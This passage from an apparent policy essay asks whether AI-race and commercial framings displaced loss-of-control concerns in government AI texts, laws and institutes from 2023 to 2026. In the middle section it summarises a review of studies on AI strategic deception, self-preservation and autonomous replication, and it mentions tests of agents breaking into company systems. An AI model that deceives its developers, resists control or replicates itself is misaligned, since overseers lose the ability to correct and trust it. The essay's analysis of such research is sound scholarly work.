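All three texts from 2023 mention loss of control, but of the three from 2025 and 2026, only the Action Plan does. This supports the view that official language moved away from the subject. It gives less support to the idea that talk of a race pushed the subject out, because the Action Plan contains both race language and loss of control, while the G7 statement dropped safety in favor of prosperity. Kraus notes that the G7 statement also omits deepfake fraud and biological threats, so misuse disappeared from it along with loss of control.

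The last column shows a smaller change. Two of the three texts from 2023 attached no obligation to their warnings, so governments gave up little legal force when they stopped repeating the warnings. Biden's order and the AI Act did create duties, and those in the AI Act still apply. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, also points out that promises and priorities differ from results. National strategies show what institutions hope to do, so finding out what they did requires other evidence.

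The choice of texts could easily bias the result. All eight are prominent, some because they mention loss of control or conspicuously fail to. If SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice replaced the 2025 G7 statement and Trump's 2026 order, every text from 2025 onward would address loss of control, and attention to it would appear steady or even growing. If the 2023 texts included a few ordinary plans for data centers, concern that year would appear lower. The table also mixes declarations with laws, counts a single clause the same as a whole chapter, and leaves out China.

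Comparing similar texts from the same source is safer. The table contains two such pairs, the G7 texts and the presidents' orders. Both show a decline, but this is a small sample. A proper study would take every document of one type from each government and year, and use coders who did not know the hypothesis. The federal archive that Hung and colleagues used would be a good place to start.

### Other reasons for the change

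Trump's election is the most obvious rival explanation, and a very good one for the United States. It may also explain some of the international texts. The G7 issues statements that all its members can accept, and Kraus suggests that leaders hoping to ease tensions with Trump may have hesitated to press for policies he disliked.

But several shifts came before the U.S. presidential election of November 2024, so its winner did not cause them. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in November 2023. Canada promised 40 times as much money for computing as for safety in April 2024. In July 2024, NATO planned to adopt new technology faster, and in a summary published later it described the need to "win the technology adoption race". Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. These decisions had different subjects, and only some directly concerned loss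 of control.

The election was also subject to some commercial influence. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump. But Musk had backed SB 1047 and warned for years that AI could threaten human survival, so his donations are a poor measure of industry's hostility to safety rules.

The word "safety" had meanwhile acquired partisan associations. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff observe in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early American policymaking on AI had appeared bipartisan. By April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz was accusing a nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he called censorship under Biden. The Action Plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's framework for managing AI risks.

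If the "safety" label was the problem, similar work should have survived under other names, and some of it did. Britain's renamed AI Security Institute kept studying whether models could copy themselves, and the Action Plan called for research on "control" and "robustness". Counting uses of the word "safety" will therefore overstate the decline. But the label does not explain why testing under Trump's 2026 order covers only hacking, since officials could also have described a test of whether models evade human operators as a security test.

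Rivalry with China might have pushed governments toward speed without help from any company, but the timing only partly fits this explanation. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, even though relations were already poor. Biden and Xi Jinping later agreed on limits to AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, and their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. Kraus also points out that American searches for "AI race" rose after the release of ChatGPT, as did official concern about loss of control. Both grew together for a time, contrary to what a simple theory of displacement would predict.

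DeepSeek's R1 model is a more plausible cause of a sudden change, since it convinced many Americans that their country's lead in AI was small. But DeepSeek published it on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, so we cannot use timing to separate the model's effects from those of the new administration.

AI had also become more useful and commercially successful. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, and Anthropic was reportedly earning over $333 million a month. Governments could see this without being lobbied. Growing benefits would explain a gradual shift across many countries better than an election in one of them would, and they fit the G7's return to the optimistic tone it had used before ChatGPT. But those benefits also made AI companies' sales pitches more persuasive, so it is hard to distinguish governments'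 enthusiasm for AI from the companies' influence.

Finally, officials may have decided that the evidence for loss of control was too weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. The paper defines loss of control broadly, to cover any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Three of its authors independently rated whether each experiment measured the right property, covered enough of it and was likely to hold outside the laboratory.

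Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The evidence for strategic deception was the broadest, while the two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. None of the studies scored high on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues say this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test could itself be irresponsible. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, but a campaigner would probably have chosen a stronger verdict than "weakly plausible".

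On this evidence, an official could honestly rank cyberattacks above loss of control. But uncertainty alone does not explain why attention fell, because official language weakened as the evidence grew stronger. Governments endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, before researchers had published some of the best-known experiments on models that deceive their developers. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the 2026 tests in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

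Uncertainty better explains why loss of control was easy to drop once something else had changed. A government looking for subjects to cut will find it easier to drop one that experts dispute. Uncertainty and commercial framing therefore complement each other as explanations as much as they compete, since a company can gain a lot by repeating a reasonable doubt.

### Rhetoric, institutions and law

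The strongest evidence of displacement is in rhetoric. Between 2023 and 2025, safety became much less prominent in statements from the G7, the international summits and the White House. Kraus lists exceptions, including new agreements between safety institutes and a UN plan for a scientific panel, but considers them a shrinking minority. The decline was not permanent, as Andy Burnham's call for human control in November 2026 shows.

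The evidence that commercial framings caused the decline is only moderate. Officials repeated several of the companies' arguments, sometimes in similar words, and industry had promoted many of them first. But the election, the politics of the word "safety" and AI's commercial success would probably have produced much of the decline anyway. The decline also affected safety in general, including some forms of misuse, so it is not specific evidence about loss of control.

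The evidence on institutions' mandates and budgets is mixed. The clearest case of crowding out is the American center, CAISI, whose mandate to focus on "demonstrable risks" leaves little room for loss of control. By contrast, when South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, the science ministry listed three kinds of risk for it to address: AI's technical limitations, human misuse and potential loss of control.

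The comparison is useful because South Korea also wants to win the AI race. Its government has since paid for domestic companies to develop national AI models, and the institute's first director described the institute as a partner that would help Korean companies compete, not as a regulator. A government can evidently pursue sovereign AI and still assign someone to study loss of control. However, the two mandates date from different times, since South Korea wrote its list before Trump returned to office, and a founding mandate doesn't show how much time the institute spends on each risk.

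Britain's institute kept working on loss of control after it changed its name, and the EU's AI Office gained new powers over the most capable models. Budgets also show no clear transfer of money from safety to computing, and in Canada spending on both rose. The evidence for institutional displacement is therefore moderately strong in the United States and weak in the other countries.

The evidence for a general claim of crowding out is weakest in binding law, although the best individual case also comes from there. Since 2023, the EU and California have both added duties for developers of the most capable models, though California's are narrower than those in the bill Newsom vetoed.

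Trump revoked the federal requirement to report safety tests, but the election explains that loss better than any commercial framing does. The requirement was also unusually easy to remove because it depended on an executive order, which the next president could cancel. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that Congress had enacted no binding federal law on AI by early 2026.

SB 1047 remains the strongest case of commercial displacement in law, but the evidence is only moderate because Newsom also had his own reasons for vetoing it.
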